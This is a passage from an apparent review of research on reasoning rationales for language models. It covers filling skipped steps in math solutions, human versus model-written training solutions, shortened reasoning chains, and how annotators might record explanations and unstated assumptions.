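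Accuracy rose in all four cases. The extra text alone might have helped, so the researchers also had a model write steps at randomly chosen places. For Qwen on NuminaMath, this raised average accuracy by 0.64 points, compared with 3.39 when the steps went into detected gaps. For Qwen on MetaMathQA, random steps added 1.82 points and filling detected gaps added 3.36. For Llama on MetaMathQA, random steps made almost no difference (−0.03), while filling detected gaps added 1.35. More text sometimes helps a little, but where it goes seems to matter more.

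The largest gain, 5.87 points, is less reliable than it looks because it is an average that gives equal weight to each test, including one with only 40 problems. Accuracy on that test rose by 15.63 points, while the average gain on the other five was about 3.9.

Another check in the paper suggests that chance considerably affects the size of the improvement. The researchers sorted the steps added to NuminaMath by whether they came at the beginning, middle or end of a solution, and removed one group at a time. Removing the middle steps, which were 56% of the additions, lowered Qwen's average accuracy by 3.41 points, while removing the final steps, which were under 2%, lowered it by 3.04. So few steps seem unlikely to account for nearly the whole improvement, so separate training runs may differ by a few points by chance. The consistent direction of the four main results is better evidence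 than the size of any one of them.

Repairs also helped with solutions written by another language model, raising Qwen's average from 55.23% to 58.25%, so language models skip steps too. On five logic tests, models trained on repaired mathematics did better on average, by 2.99 points for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen. But on FOLIO, the collection of logic problems that P-FOLIO is built on, Llama improved by 5.92 points while Qwen got worse by 2.96.

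*Mind the Gap* acknowledges that some inserted steps may be wrong, and that it tested only mathematics data and fairly small models. A much more capable model might need fewer of the missing steps filled in.

### Human-written and model-written reasoning

Careful solutions by human experts often make worse training data than solutions written by other models, which suggests that completeness isn't what matters most. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared human solutions with two sets of machine-written ones, one with correct final answers and one with wrong ones.

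Two of the models scored 17% and 19% on competition mathematics when trained on human solutions, and both scored 23% when trained on machine-written ones. For the smaller model, even machine-written solutions with wrong answers were better training data than the human solutions. Many of these wrong solutions contain sound steps before the mistake.

The correctness of the training solutions still mattered in a harder task, where models had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. Before training, the models solved almost none of these problems. They solved 16% to 21% after training on failed solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones.

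Chandra and colleagues think machine-written solutions work better because they are closer to what the model would write itself. To test this, they had a language model paraphrase the human solutions, which improved the results. This suggests that the difference comes from style rather than missing steps, although a model paraphrasing a terse solution may also fill in a step or two.

The 50 solutions that Du and colleagues collected from former competitors are stronger evidence that detail alone is not enough. These volunteers often explained more than a textbook would, and over four versions they added headings, false starts and simplified special cases.

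| Training solutions | Average length in tokens | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human, second version | 2,840 | 5.0% |
| Human, third version | 3,088 | 3.9% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model with instructions | 2,591 | 7.8% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model with instructions and examples | 1,367 | 10.0% |
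| Written by a reasoning model | 3,444 | 19.3% |

The human solutions became longer without becoming more useful. The most useful version was less than half as long as the version it was edited from. Length does not explain the advantage of the reasoning model's solutions, since they were only slightly longer than the final human version.

Style may also explain part of the benefit in *Mind the Gap*, because a model wrote the added steps and they could have made the solutions sound more like a model's. But a model also wrote the steps added at random places, and those helped less. Style and completeness probably both matter, and neither study separates them fully.

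### When a model can do without the missing part

Sometimes a model does better without an explanation that people would consider helpful. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) put eight worked examples before a question and compared three kinds of example: a correct answer alone, a wrong and a correct answer, and both answers with a rationale identifying the mistake.

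In one example, a box holds four bags of 20 cookies, and each cookie has 20 calories. The wrong answer calculates 400 calories per bag, then divides by four to get 100. The correct answer multiplies 80 cookies by 20 calories to get 1,600. The rationale adds that one should multiply by the number of bags instead of dividing.

Across seven models, four mathematics datasets and several tasks, examples without the rationale gave better results than examples with it in 88% of comparisons, and better results than correct answers alone in 85%. The average advantage was modest. Leaving out the rationale raised accuracy on new problems by 1.9 percentage points.

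Models that had seen only wrong and correct answers, without rationales, seem to have worked out the missing explanations. Four people scored models' explanations of mistakes from 0 to 2. Explanations from these models averaged 0.98, compared with 1.01 for models that had seen example rationales and 0.68 for models that had seen only correct answers.

The rationales that Alazraki and colleagues removed explained something the audience can supply. Someone who compares the two cookie calculations can see that one divides where the other multiplies. But both answers still contain their working, so the result does not show that models can learn as well from answers without it. The experiment also put the examples in a prompt rather than training models on them, and GPT-4, not people, wrote the rationales.

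Research on shortening models' reasoning sometimes reveals more about repetition than about gaps. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that two chains of reasoning of similar length can differ greatly in how much information they contain, because one may keep checking the same result. It measures repetition with file compression, since repetitive text shrinks more.

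*ChainPrune* (2026) shortened chains by about 27% with no loss of accuracy by merging steps that mean the same thing while keeping the main logic. The shorter chains therefore need not have more gaps. They also had 57.8% fewer faulty steps.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) ran a harsher test by stopping models partway through their reasoning and making them answer. With the first three-quarters of their reasoning, models were almost as accurate as before, and some answers that had been wrong became right. With only the first quarter, they lost slightly more than half of their originally correct answers. The last part of a reasoning chain often adds little, but the earlier steps usually matter. The test cut the models' reasoning as they answered, so it doesn't show how training on shortened chains would affect a model.

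The value of written steps also depends on the task. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026), models were trained to analyse scientific arguments on data with or without reasoning chains. Without the chains, they were far worse at detecting claims, but they classified evidence and wrote rebuttals about as well. A dataset builder would therefore do better to test a few hundred items with and without chains than to assume every label needs a full derivation.

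### What to ask annotators for

Asking people for all the evidence makes most sense when researchers want to score highlights, though people may still miss some. DeYoung and colleagues hired three people to mark all the evidence in articles for yes-or-no questions. On average, each person missed about 27% of the words that the majority marked, and about 35% of the words they did mark were not in the majority's selection.

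Complete highlights may not be worth the extra effort for training, since Zaidan and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy with half of their rationales. A general request for more detail in free text also looks unpromising, given the experiment with the 50 mathematics problems.

Specific follow-up questions are more likely to help. Cruz and Lombrozo's follow-up questions made readers less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon, and researchers could ask annotators similar questions before accepting a rationale. For multiple-choice items, they could ask why each of the other answers is wrong, because ordinary rationales often leave this out.

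ECQA's annotators explained every answer option. When Yao and colleagues gave these explanations to a model trained without explanations, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 74.6%. With the much shorter CoS-E explanations for the same collection of questions, accuracy barely changed (60.8% to 61.0%). Part of ECQA's advantage may come from revealing the answer more clearly, so the result supports asking annotators about alternatives but doesn't prove that doing so improves reasoning. None of these studies compared the same annotators with and without follow-up questions.

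Several explainers can fill one another's gaps. Hase and Bansal split each explanation in their number task into two halves, so that neither was enough alone. When the model got the right halves together, it did as well as with whole explanations, at about 98%. When it had to learn which explanations to look up, it did 6 to 8 points worse. Real explanations do not come in matching halves. For scoring, researchers should keep different people's explanations separate, so that a model can match any valid reason rather than all of them. For training, using several writers may also mix styles, which Du and colleagues suspected made their human solutions less useful.

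Citing premises works well for tasks where the text contains everything needed, such as logic problems. Ansari and Liza's check of P-FOLIO showed that citations let a program find the exact step that lacks support. Citing works less well for everyday topics, because annotators would first have to write down the common knowledge they wanted to cite.

Recording gaps instead of filling them may take the least work. An annotator could write down what they took for granted, such as "I assume that people who appear to be attending a festival are attending it." Someone training a model could then decide whether to add the premise, and someone scoring a model would know not to penalise it for stating the premise.

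There is only indirect evidence that having annotators record their unstated assumptions would help. In *Mind the Gap*, steps inserted at detected gaps helped more than steps inserted at random, so knowing where the gaps are is valuable. A general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters that looked for gaps afterwards found only about a third of the steps the researchers had deleted, while a model they trained for the job found 78%. An annotator can record assumptions while writing, but only the ones they notice. The record would miss gaps that come from ignorance, so a blank record would not mean that the rationale was complete.
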